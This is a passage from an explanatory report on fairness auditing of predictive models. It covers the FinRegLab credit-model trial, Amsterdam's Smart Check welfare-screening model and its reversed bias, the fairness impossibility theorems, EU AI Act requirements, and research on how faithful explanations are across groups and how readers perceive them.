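A tool can correctly identify the driver of a disparity and still give poor guidance on removing it. Suppose an applicant's default risk is the sum of long-term financial strain and recent income shocks. The lender measures the shocks exactly, as C, and their average is the same in both groups. It has only two rough measures of strain: A, based on late card payments, and B, based on late payments on other loans.

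Strain and C are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. A and B each equal strain plus an independent error with a variance of 0.5. Half of the applicants belong to a minority group whose average strain is 1 unit higher. The most accurate linear model is

risk = 0.4A + 0.4B + C

The gap in average scores is 0.8, and a comparison of average SHAP values correctly assigns 0.4 of it to A. How much removing A narrows the gap depends on how the auditor removes it.

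| Change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Reweight applicants so that both groups have the same distribution of A | 0.16 |
| Delete A from the formula and change nothing else | 0.40 |
| Drop A and retrain the model | 0.67 |

Reweighting has the largest effect because people with similar values of A also tend to have similar levels of strain. If the measures follow normal distributions, equalising A also shrinks the gap in B from 1 to 0.4. The fidelity test worked this way, so A would pass it easily. Retraining has the smallest effect because B's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.67, which compensates for the missing feature.

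Dropping A also removes useful information. The original model explains 90% of the variation in risk and has an SMD of 0.60. The retrained model explains 83% and has an SMD of 0.52. An automated search can adjust all the weights at once. It could reach the same SMD by keeping both measures and lowering their weights to about 0.32, and the scores would still explain 89% of the variation. If the lender accepted 83%, the search could lower the SMD to 0.39.

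The problem gets worse as the number of overlapping features grows. With ten measures of strain instead of two, dropping one and retraining would reduce the gap only from 0.952 to 0.947. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) similarly attributes the success of the automated searches to the larger number of features they take into account.

Blattner and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to help individual applicants. A short list of reasons for a refusal can be accurate without telling the applicant how to reverse it. The researchers asked the companies to recommend a few changes that would get a rejected applicant approved within a year. For XGBoost, the most successful tool's recommendations would have got 98% of applicants approved, but they averaged 235 changes per person. The least successful tool recommended four changes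 and would have got 7% approved.

### A different mix of applicants

To check whether the improvement in fairness would last if the applicants changed, the researchers built a second test set with more applicants from areas where many Black and Hispanic people live. The minority share rose from 20% to 28%. The default rate rose from 22% to 34% among minority applicants and from 13% to 19% among white applicants.

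The original models were generally less accurate and had larger disparities on the new data, but the alternatives from the automated searches were still clearly fairer than the originals. Repeating the searches on the new data brought little further benefit. The new data differed in where the applicants lived, so these results are only weak evidence of how the alternatives would perform in a later recession.

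In one round, the companies had to search without knowing which of the new applicants belonged to the minority group. Two of the automated searches could still produce fairer models by predicting minority status, but reaching the same level of fairness lowered AUC by another 1 to 2 points. This matters for the many lenders that have no data on race.

### Limits of the comparison

The models were easier to improve than a real lender's would be. The team built them for the study, without the repeated fairness testing that lenders carry out, and the models' disparities were probably larger than those of models in use. A lender that has already made the easy improvements might gain less from a search.

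The test may also have understated how well dropping features can work. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so the companies could not fully judge which ones made sense or design better substitutes. A human analyst might, for example, replace income with the ratio of debt to income instead of deleting it. Blattner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to lists of drivers that a lender uses "mechanically".

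The comparison also rests on few proposals. For the main models there were two examples of dropping, one of reweighting and three automated searches, one of which the researchers had built themselves. The companies chose their own methods, and some took on tasks they did not normally offer to clients. The results therefore show what these companies achieved, and a different team might get more out of the same technique.

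Missing repayment data also make the accuracy figures less reliable. About 45% of the training records had no repayment outcome, mainly because a lender had turned the applicant down, and the companies trained their models without these records. A fairer model would approve more applicants, some of whom may resemble those whom lenders rejected, and the data contain little evidence about whether such applicants would repay.

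### What the searches leave unexplained

An automated search can find a fairer model without showing why it is fairer. The evaluation compared the alternatives by accuracy and disparity. These measures would not reveal whether a model had started to reward an irrelevant trait, as the model that favoured long hair did. A search across 652 features has many chances to find such a trait. FinRegLab recommends further research into the alternatives, including whether the loss of accuracy falls mainly on particular groups of borrowers.

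Explanation tools may be more useful after a search than before it. A lender could run a high-fidelity tool on the old and new models and test whether any feature that gained weight is acting as a proxy. This check would still miss some combinations of features, which FinRegLab says existing tools cannot directly identify in complex models.

In 2023, FinRegLab suggested that better methods for reducing disparities might partly make up for this blind spot. If lenders could reduce disparate impact effectively, it would matter less whether a model had formed a hidden proxy. The CFPB's 2026 rule drops disparate impact, which weakens that argument for personal loans and gives lenders less reason to run the searches that worked best.

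More recently, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors for *The Fair Lending Model*. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated compliance team, but the search for less discriminatory models varied widely between firms. The study did not compare remedies, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the FinRegLab result.

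The interviews help explain why lenders still examine features individually. According to Black and colleagues, compliance teams review each input to prevent disparate treatment, asking whether it has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute. Dropping a feature that fails this review can be justified even if the approval gap stays the same, because the purpose is to keep a proxy out of the model. But the second test measures only correlation, not how much the model relies on the feature. In the FinRegLab trial, the approaches that left out this reliance were the least successful at finding what drove the model's disparities.

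## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a readable model that was corrected and stayed biased

It is easiest to review a model's features one by one when the model keeps them separate. Amsterdam chose such a model for Smart Check, a system it began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. The city left protected attributes out of the model, tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found. When the corrected model screened new applications in 2023, the bias had reversed, and the city stopped the project that November.

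Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the Rotterdam audit, requested the code and documents in January 2023 and received them almost at once. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead wrote tests that officials ran on the real data. The journalists had to trust the totals the city sent back. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

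### How an explainable boosting machine works

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM calculates the probability p that an application deserves investigation from a sum:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and positive when p is higher. β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone, and f_j is the curve for feature j. The last sum covers any pairs of features that the model combines.

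The training algorithm builds the curves from very small decision trees. It fits a tree using only the first feature, fits a second tree to the remaining errors using only the second feature, and continues through the list. It repeats this cycle many times in small steps, so the order of the features makes little difference. Each feature's curve is the sum of its trees. Rotterdam's model also added up trees, but each tree could mix several features, so no feature had a curve of its own.

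Suppose β₀ is −0.30. An applicant's record adds 0.40 for an earlier benefit, subtracts 0.20 for assets and adds 0.35 for the number of addresses on file. The total is 0.25, which gives a probability of 56.2%. Smart Check flagged applications with a score above 0.56, so it would flag this one. If the addresses added only 0.25, the probability would be 53.7% and the application would pass. (These values are invented, but the calculation is the one an EBM uses.)

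Anyone with the curves can check each step. If the model has no pair terms, a feature's interventional Shapley value for an applicant, in log-odds, is the height of the feature's curve at that applicant's value minus the curve's average height.

Like any readable rule, the curves do not show which groups of people tend to have which characteristics, such as whether migrants are more likely to have four addresses. If two features overlap, as the two measures of financial strain did in the credit example, the algorithm may split their effect between two curves that each look unimportant.

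Readability is nevertheless a common demand. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), its advice on Rotterdam's model, the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit concludes that algorithms that select welfare recipients for re-investigation must be explainable. It rules out XGBoost on this ground, but Smart Check would have met the condition.

### The inputs and the training data

The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. None recorded sex, nationality or age, and the designers also avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. After the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided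 on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register.

The Participation Council, an advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates, began reviewing the plans in late 2021. It objected to year of birth as a risk factor, and the city removed age and some other variables. The council still asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

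The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The figures differ because the training data covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. The city also acknowledged that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

### The first test

In 2022 the city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

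| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

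By the first three measures the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it disadvantaged Dutch ones. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data had applications that deserved investigation. Such high shares are typical of past investigations, so the table is probably a poor guide to how often the model would flag ordinary applicants. The model flagged about 59% of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation and 44% of the Dutch ones.

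People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

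The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the second row of the table. It reasoned that an unfounded investigation harms the applicant and that each group should bear the same amount of this harm. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this metric put too much weight on the efficiency of the predictions.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general manual for developers, gives similar reasoning. When a model triggers something unpleasant, developers should compare false positives, dividing by the number of people in the group, the number flagged, or the number with nothing wrong, depending on whom they are worried about. Dividing by the whole group is easier in practice because developers don't need to know how many unflagged applications were sound. A welfare office rarely knows this, since it doesn't investigate most of them.

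The measure has a weakness when base rates differ, because

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group with nothing wrong

If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, it would have met its target. But only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications, so their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. An honest non-Dutch applicant would have remained about 30% more likely to face an investigation than an honest Dutch one.

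The handbook also advises developers to use error measures only if they trust the labels, and otherwise to consider alternatives such as counterfactual fairness. All the error measures in the table depend on labels that the city considered partly subjective.

### Correcting the model

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data, a method related to the reweighing used in fairness-aware training. Among cases that warranted investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the opposite among the other cases. On the earlier data, the retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications to investigate.

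Nationality was not an input, so the correction could work only by changing the curves of other features. For example, if non-Western applicants tended to have more addresses, the new weights would flatten the curve for addresses. That would also lower the scores of Dutch applicants with many addresses, and other curves might become steeper to compensate. The correction could therefore raise or lower the scores of people the city had not considered.

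Something similar may have happened to parents. The first version was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap widened after the reweighting. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. Men also remained at a disadvantage, because the city had not tried to correct it.

The effect on parents is the kind of problem that an EBM makes easy to trace. An auditor can subtract each old curve from the new one and average the change over the members of a group. Leaving out pair terms, the change in the group's average log-odds is

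Δβ₀ + Σ E[ Δf_j(x_j) | group ]

Comparing the model's terms for parents and non-parents would show which features made the two groups' scores differ. But the auditor must first think to compare these groups and know which applicants have children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect combinations of groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

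### The 2023 pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations, which the city had built it to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

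The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center text, however, describes a human reviewing each application in parallel.

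The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the gap would be only about 1.4 standard deviations, below the usual threshold of two. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the same relative gap would just exceed the threshold. The measured bias had reversed, but the pilot may have been too small to rule out chance.

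This uncertainty was enough for the city to stop the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about another year of testing. De Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, announced the end of the pilot in late November, and the city council later agreed.

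The city then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the concerns about the model also applied to the caseworkers' decisions. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

### Possible causes of the reversal

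**A changed population.** A model can be fair to one set of applicants and unfair to another without changing at all. For each group, the false positive share is the share of applicants the model flags multiplied by the share of those flagged who have nothing wrong. Both depend on who applies. In this invented example, the same model flags everyone with several earlier addresses:

| Applicants | Flagged | Nothing wrong, among those flagged | False positive share |
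|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier data, Dutch | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Earlier data, non-Dutch | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| New data, Dutch | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| New data, non-Dutch | 12% | 80% | 9.6% |

The corrected model meets the city's standard on applications from 2021–22, but puts Dutch applicants at a disadvantage on those from 2023. Amsterdam's training data certainly differed from ordinary applications, but there is less evidence that the applications themselves changed between the two periods. Some of the apparent fairness may also have been luck, since the city went ahead with the corrected model because of its good results on the 2021–22 data.

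EBM software usually plots the number of training cases along each curve, and the city could have compared those counts with incoming applications. The comparison would have revealed a change in applicants' features, such as fewer people with several addresses, but not a change in how often people with the same features make mistakes.

The labels depend on investigators' judgment. If investigators are quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they will count some unfounded flags as correct. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 60 applications in each group have nothing wrong with them. If investigators wrongly find a problem with 10 of those 60 non-Dutch applications, they will record 60 false positives for the Dutch group and 50 for the non-Dutch group, and the model will seem biased against Dutch applicants.

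This could help explain why the pilot produced the same pattern as the caseworkers' own decisions. It can't easily explain the whole reversal, because the first test showed the opposite pattern and its labels also came from human judgements. The investigators might have applied different standards when their findings had real consequences, but there is no direct evidence of this.

A curve that rises with the number of addresses looks the same whether people who move often make more mistakes or investigators search their files more thoroughly. To distinguish the two, the city would have needed a second team to judge a sample of applications without knowing the applicants' nationality or the first team's verdict.

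The threshold score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1. If half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of real applications do, we have to multiply those odds by 7/93, which gives a true probability at the threshold of about 9% instead of 56%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation takes the caseworkers' 7% as the true rate and assumes that the features are distributed as in the training data, both among applications with a problem and among those without one.

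The threshold therefore probably explains much of the increase in investigations. Lighthouse Reports reaches the same conclusion from the large number of false positives relative to false negatives, and notes that raising the threshold would have been an easy fix. The threshold is a weaker explanation for the reversed bias. Changing it can affect which group has more false positives if the groups' scores are spread differently, but nothing published shows that this happened.

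The model's readability did help here. Typical scores are near 50% when half of the training cases are positive, so anyone who saw such scores and knew the 7% figure could have questioned the threshold, although counting the labels would have given them the same information.

### Does reducing one disparity have to increase another?

The reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives on the earlier data, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls such a result "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ. It argues that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, but the impossibility theorems do not prove a claim this strong.

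Chouldechova's theorem follows from an equation that holds for any group. If b is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate and TPR the true positive rate (the share of problem cases found), then

FPR = [ b / (1 − b) ] × [ FDR / (1 − FDR) ] × TPR

For Amsterdam's non-Dutch applicants this gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.44, as in the table. If two groups have different base rates but the same FDR and TPR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives or finds no problem cases.

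Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people with a problem have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without one. A model can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

Both theorems show that the gaps on several measures cannot all be zero at once, but they do not imply that shrinking one gap must widen another. The table below compares the first version of Smart Check with two hypothetical models applied to groups with the same base rates. All figures are gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points.

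| Model | False positive share | False positive rate | False discovery rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, first version | 4.0 | 18.0 | 6.3 | 18.5 |
| More accurate: finds 90% of problem cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others in each group | 0.6 | 0 | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Equal flags: flags 35% of each group, 40% of them wrongly | 0 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |

Both models reduce every gap in the table. The first would require much better information than Amsterdam had. The second is possible even with poor information, but it would find only about 35% of the non-Dutch problem cases, down from 59%. It also shows that the false positive share (the measure the city chose), the false discovery rate and the share flagged can each be equal across groups at the same time, which is consistent with the theorems.

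The trade-off that Lighthouse Reports observed in Amsterdam was still likely. Non-Dutch applicants started with more false positives but a lower false discovery rate. The usual way to reduce their false positives is to flag only those with higher scores. These flags are usually more reliable, so the false discovery rate of non-Dutch applicants falls further below that of Dutch applicants. A developer who cannot make the model more accurate will often face this trade-off because of how the model ranks people, not because of the theorems.

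The theorems also don't show that helping migrants had to harm parents, which Lighthouse Reports also describes as unavoidable. The city based its weights only on nationality. It could have included parenthood or searched for a model with small gaps for both groups, although each additional group leaves fewer records to test.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would probably class a system like Smart Check as high-risk. Annex III lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and the exemption for minor preparatory tasks does not apply to systems that profile people. The rules for such systems were due to take effect in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 but left the data governance duties unchanged, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The Act will take full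 effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mainly provided more time.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations but planned to screen every applicant, so it would have had to justify using that data. Developers must also monitor a system after its release, and public authorities must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or a maximum gap between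 groups.

**Sensitive data.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems where using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Developers must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from third parties, and delete it after correcting the bias. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception beyond high-risk systems. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so the city could test for bias on those grounds without the exception, but a test by ethnic origin would normally need it.

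When a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act gives them a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because this right applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The GDPR already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula does not satisfy it. Smart Check's three human steps might have put it outside the GDPR rule, although the court has also treated a score as a decision when others rely on it heavily.

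An EBM makes individual explanations easy to provide, so a flagged applicant in Amsterdam could have learned exactly how many points each feature added. But only group totals can show that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men.

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one, prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Until then, a city in Amsterdam's position has to choose its own fairness measure and be able to defend it.

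## How accurate explanations are for different groups, and what readers make of them

Amsterdam could read Smart Check's curves directly, so it didn't need a separate explanation, which could have been wrong. For most other models, auditors and officials rely on an approximation, and two approximations of the same model can disagree, as happened with the commercial credit tools. An approximation can also be accurate for most people but wrong about a minority. Even when it is accurate for everyone, it helps only if its readers draw the right conclusions. Researchers have tested accuracy by comparing explanations with the models they describe, and have also tested whether people who are shown explanations notice bias.

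### How a 90% faithful surrogate can mislead

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. An auditor fits a simple surrogate to the lender's model, and the two agree on 900 of the 1,000 applications, a fidelity of 90%.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Approved by the model | 450 (50%) | 10 (10%) |
| Approved by the surrogate | 450 (50%) | 60 (60%) |
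| Same decision from both | 850 (94%) | 50 (50%) |

The model approves minority applicants at a fifth of the majority's rate, but an auditor who studied only the surrogate would conclude that the model slightly favours them. Among the majority, the surrogate wrongly approves 25 people and wrongly rejects 25, so its approval rate matches the model's. All 50 of its errors about the minority are approvals. This could happen if the model sets a higher income requirement for people with irregular earnings, most of whom belong to the minority, and the surrogate applies one requirement to everyone. The software fits the surrogate to all the applicants together, so the 100 minority applicants have little influence on the result.

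Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove how such errors distort an audit of demographic parity:

surrogate's gap = model's gap + difference between the groups' average errors

The surrogate's error for a person is its output minus the model's. In the example, the model's gap is 40 percentage points in the majority's favour. The surrogate's average error is 0 for the majority and +50 points for the minority, so its gap is 40 + (0 − 50) = −10 points, which is 10 points in the minority's favour.

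Equal fidelity would not guarantee a correct audit either. If a surrogate wrongly predicts approval for 10% of the majority and rejection for 10% of the minority, and makes no other errors, it is equally faithful to both groups but overstates the gap in approval rates by 20 percentage points.

### Fidelity measured group by group

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity separately for each group in four datasets: the Adult census records, bar exam results for 20,427 law students, deaths among 21,139 intensive-care patients, and reoffending among 6,150 defendants. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network without the protected attribute.

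They then explained both models with four methods. LIME and SHAP explain individual decisions. The other two approximate the whole model, one with a short decision tree and the other with a generalized additive model, which resembles an explainable boosting machine without the pairwise terms. The table gives LIME's results for the neural networks, in percentage points.

| Data and groups | Worst-served group's fidelity, below average | Average difference in fidelity between groups | Error in the gap between average scores |
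|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Bar exam, five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Intensive care, two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending, two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case, so the average did not reveal the large gaps between groups in the first two rows. The gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, at most 2.4 points, probably because LIME's models are also linear. The two whole-model surrogates had smaller gaps than LIME on the Adult network, at 2.4 and 3.4 points. On the bar exam, however, the racial group with the lowest fidelity was still 11.5 to 13.5 points below average.

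The advantaged group sometimes gets the less accurate explanations. This happened to men on the Adult data, as can be inferred from the fidelity figures. The group with the lower fidelity was 20.6 points below the other group but only 6.9 points below the average, so it must be the larger group, and men make up two-thirds of the records. Women may have been easier to describe because few of them earn more than $50,000, so a surrogate that predicts a low income for nearly all women will usually match the model.

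The last column matters more to an auditor checking demographic parity. On the Adult data, the fidelity gap was 20.6 points, but LIME's error in the difference between men's and women's average scores would have been only 0.8 points. For intensive care, the fidelity gap was small, but the error of 1.7 points was almost as large as the network's parity gap of about 2 points. An auditor should therefore check the direction of a surrogate's errors as well as their number.

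SHAP had no fidelity gaps, but this doesn't show that its explanations were useful. Shapley values always add up to the model's score, even when they don't divide it usefully among the features. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to a few features, as a lender might in a letter to a customer, it had gaps too.

#### Possible causes and attempted repairs

The fidelity gaps were largest for the two datasets on which the models had the largest disparities. Balagopalan and colleagues suspected that both problems arise because other features reveal a person's group. To test this, they retrained the intensive-care models on ten features almost unrelated to sex, and the fidelity gaps of the whole-model surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points.

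That result is weak evidence about the cause, because the retrained models predicted death for only about 3% of patients. A surrogate that predicted survival for everyone would have agreed with them about 97% of the time. Most of the gap may have disappeared because the retrained models' predictions varied less and were easier to imitate. The same test on the bar-exam data was uninformative, since the retrained models gave everyone the same prediction.

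Making the model fairer had mixed effects on the fidelity gap. After adversarial debiasing reduced the bar-exam network's parity gap from 14 to 9 points, the decision tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But when the researchers measured fidelity by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the tree's fidelity gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points.

They also tried to repair the explanations directly. For LIME, they fitted each local model twice, the second time giving extra weight to the cases the first fit got wrong. For neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, although gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. For the decision tree, they copied records from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This usually made little difference, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive-care data. No single repair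 worked everywhere, so an auditor has to measure fidelity by group each time.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law school admissions officer who consults a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. With 60,000 applicants a year, more than 200 would have received a wrong decision because of the fidelity gap. But the simulation took its assumptions about how explanations affect people from an experiment on a different task, so it illustrates a possible harm without showing that it occurs.

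### Can an explanation itself be unfair?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, argue that researchers should study the fairness of explanations separately from the fairness of decisions. They give the example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The lender approves both, but one applicant's explanation contains a heavy penalty for debt and the other's a generous reward for income. An audit of approvals would find nothing wrong. Their definition of fair explanations is

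P( E(X) | X_rel = x_rel, A = a ) = P( E(X) | X_rel = x_rel, A = b )

where E(X) is the explanation, A is the person's group and X_rel stands for the features relevant to the task. People with the same relevant features should receive the same explanations, or at least the same mix of explanations, whatever their group.

This condition improves on the Equal Treatment Inspector because it compares only people with the same relevant features, but the result depends on which features count as relevant. The hiring model that favoured long hair fails if only work experience is relevant, because women and men with equal experience receive different explanations on average. It passes if hair length is also relevant, because any two people with the same experience and hair length receive the same explanation. The condition therefore can't show whether a feature is a proxy, which was the difficult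 question about Rotterdam's language inputs.

The condition also doesn't distinguish a biased model from an inaccurate explanation. In the loan example, the lender's model might weigh debt differently for the two groups, or the explanation method might have described one applicant incorrectly. The lender would need to replace the model in the first case and the explanation method in the second. An auditor also has to measure fidelity, because a method that gave everyone the same meaningless explanation would satisfy the condition.

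Popoola and Sheppard also claim that methods applied to a finished model are "structurally incapable" of certifying that it reasons fairly. The claim is convincing for an auditor who has only records of past decisions, since different models could have produced the same records. It is too strong for an auditor who can query the model, because a counterfactual test that changes only an applicant's sex can prove that the model uses sex. Proving that the model doesn't use sex would require testing every possible applicant, so finding unfairness is easier than certifying that there is none.

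A better reason to study explanations separately is that some people may be less able than others to understand them or act on them. Popoola and Sheppard call an equal ability to do so epistemic fairness, and they know of no metric for it. Experiments with readers have mostly addressed the simpler question of whether people notice bias at all. Nearly all the participants were laypeople recruited online, so trained caseworkers or auditors might respond differently.

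### Matching the explanation to the kind of unfairness

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The predictions came from a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS records, with race among its inputs. Each participant judged the predictions for six defendants and saw one of four styles of explanation.

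| Style | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Influence | How much weight the model gives each feature, the same for every defendant |
| Demographic | The share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Changes to this defendant's record that would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | The share of past defendants with the same record who had the predicted outcome |

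The experiment included two kinds of unfairness. Half of the participants judged a model that was trained on the original data and gave race a weight of 0.177, while the rest judged one that was trained on corrected data and gave race a weight of −0.036. In addition, changing race had reversed the original model's prediction for two of the six defendants.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the predictions for these two defendants as less fair than those for the other four (F = 103, p < 0.001). The difference was larger with the sensitivity style than with the influence style (p = 0.02), probably because a sensitivity explanation stated outright that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. With an influence explanation, participants had to work out that the defendant was close enough to the threshold for race to matter. Participants also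 rated the original model as less fair overall than the corrected one (p = 0.03).

Explanations can reveal that a model uses race, but readers' prior opinions can also affect whether they think that is wrong. A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and this group did not rate the original model as less fair.

The finer distinctions between styles are tentative because each combination of style and model had only about 20 participants. Sensitivity explanations appeared best at exposing the original model's use of race, but this result became statistically significant only after the researchers added participants' opinions to the analysis.

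### Understanding, information and trust

People who understand a biased model well should trust it less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, asking 818 people to judge a loan model trained on the Adult data. The model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw explanations for seven decisions, including one about a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations.

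In the first part, 438 participants each saw one of six common chart designs. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a modest correlation, r = −0.28), and a statistical analysis suggested that perceived bias explained the link. Each extra point on the comprehension test was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. After the researchers controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust. Part of this pattern may come from the questionnaire, since people who disagree that a model is fair are unlikely to say they trust it.

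Three controlled experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. The table reports Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to a chart | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
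| Changing the chart's design but not the biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.20 |

The first two rows are encouraging because clearer charts made people more suspicious of a biased model, and people trusted a fairer model more. The third is worrying because a different design made the same biased model seem fairer, even though people understood it almost equally well. Self-interest had a much larger effect than any of these changes. Participants trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one (d = 1.26).

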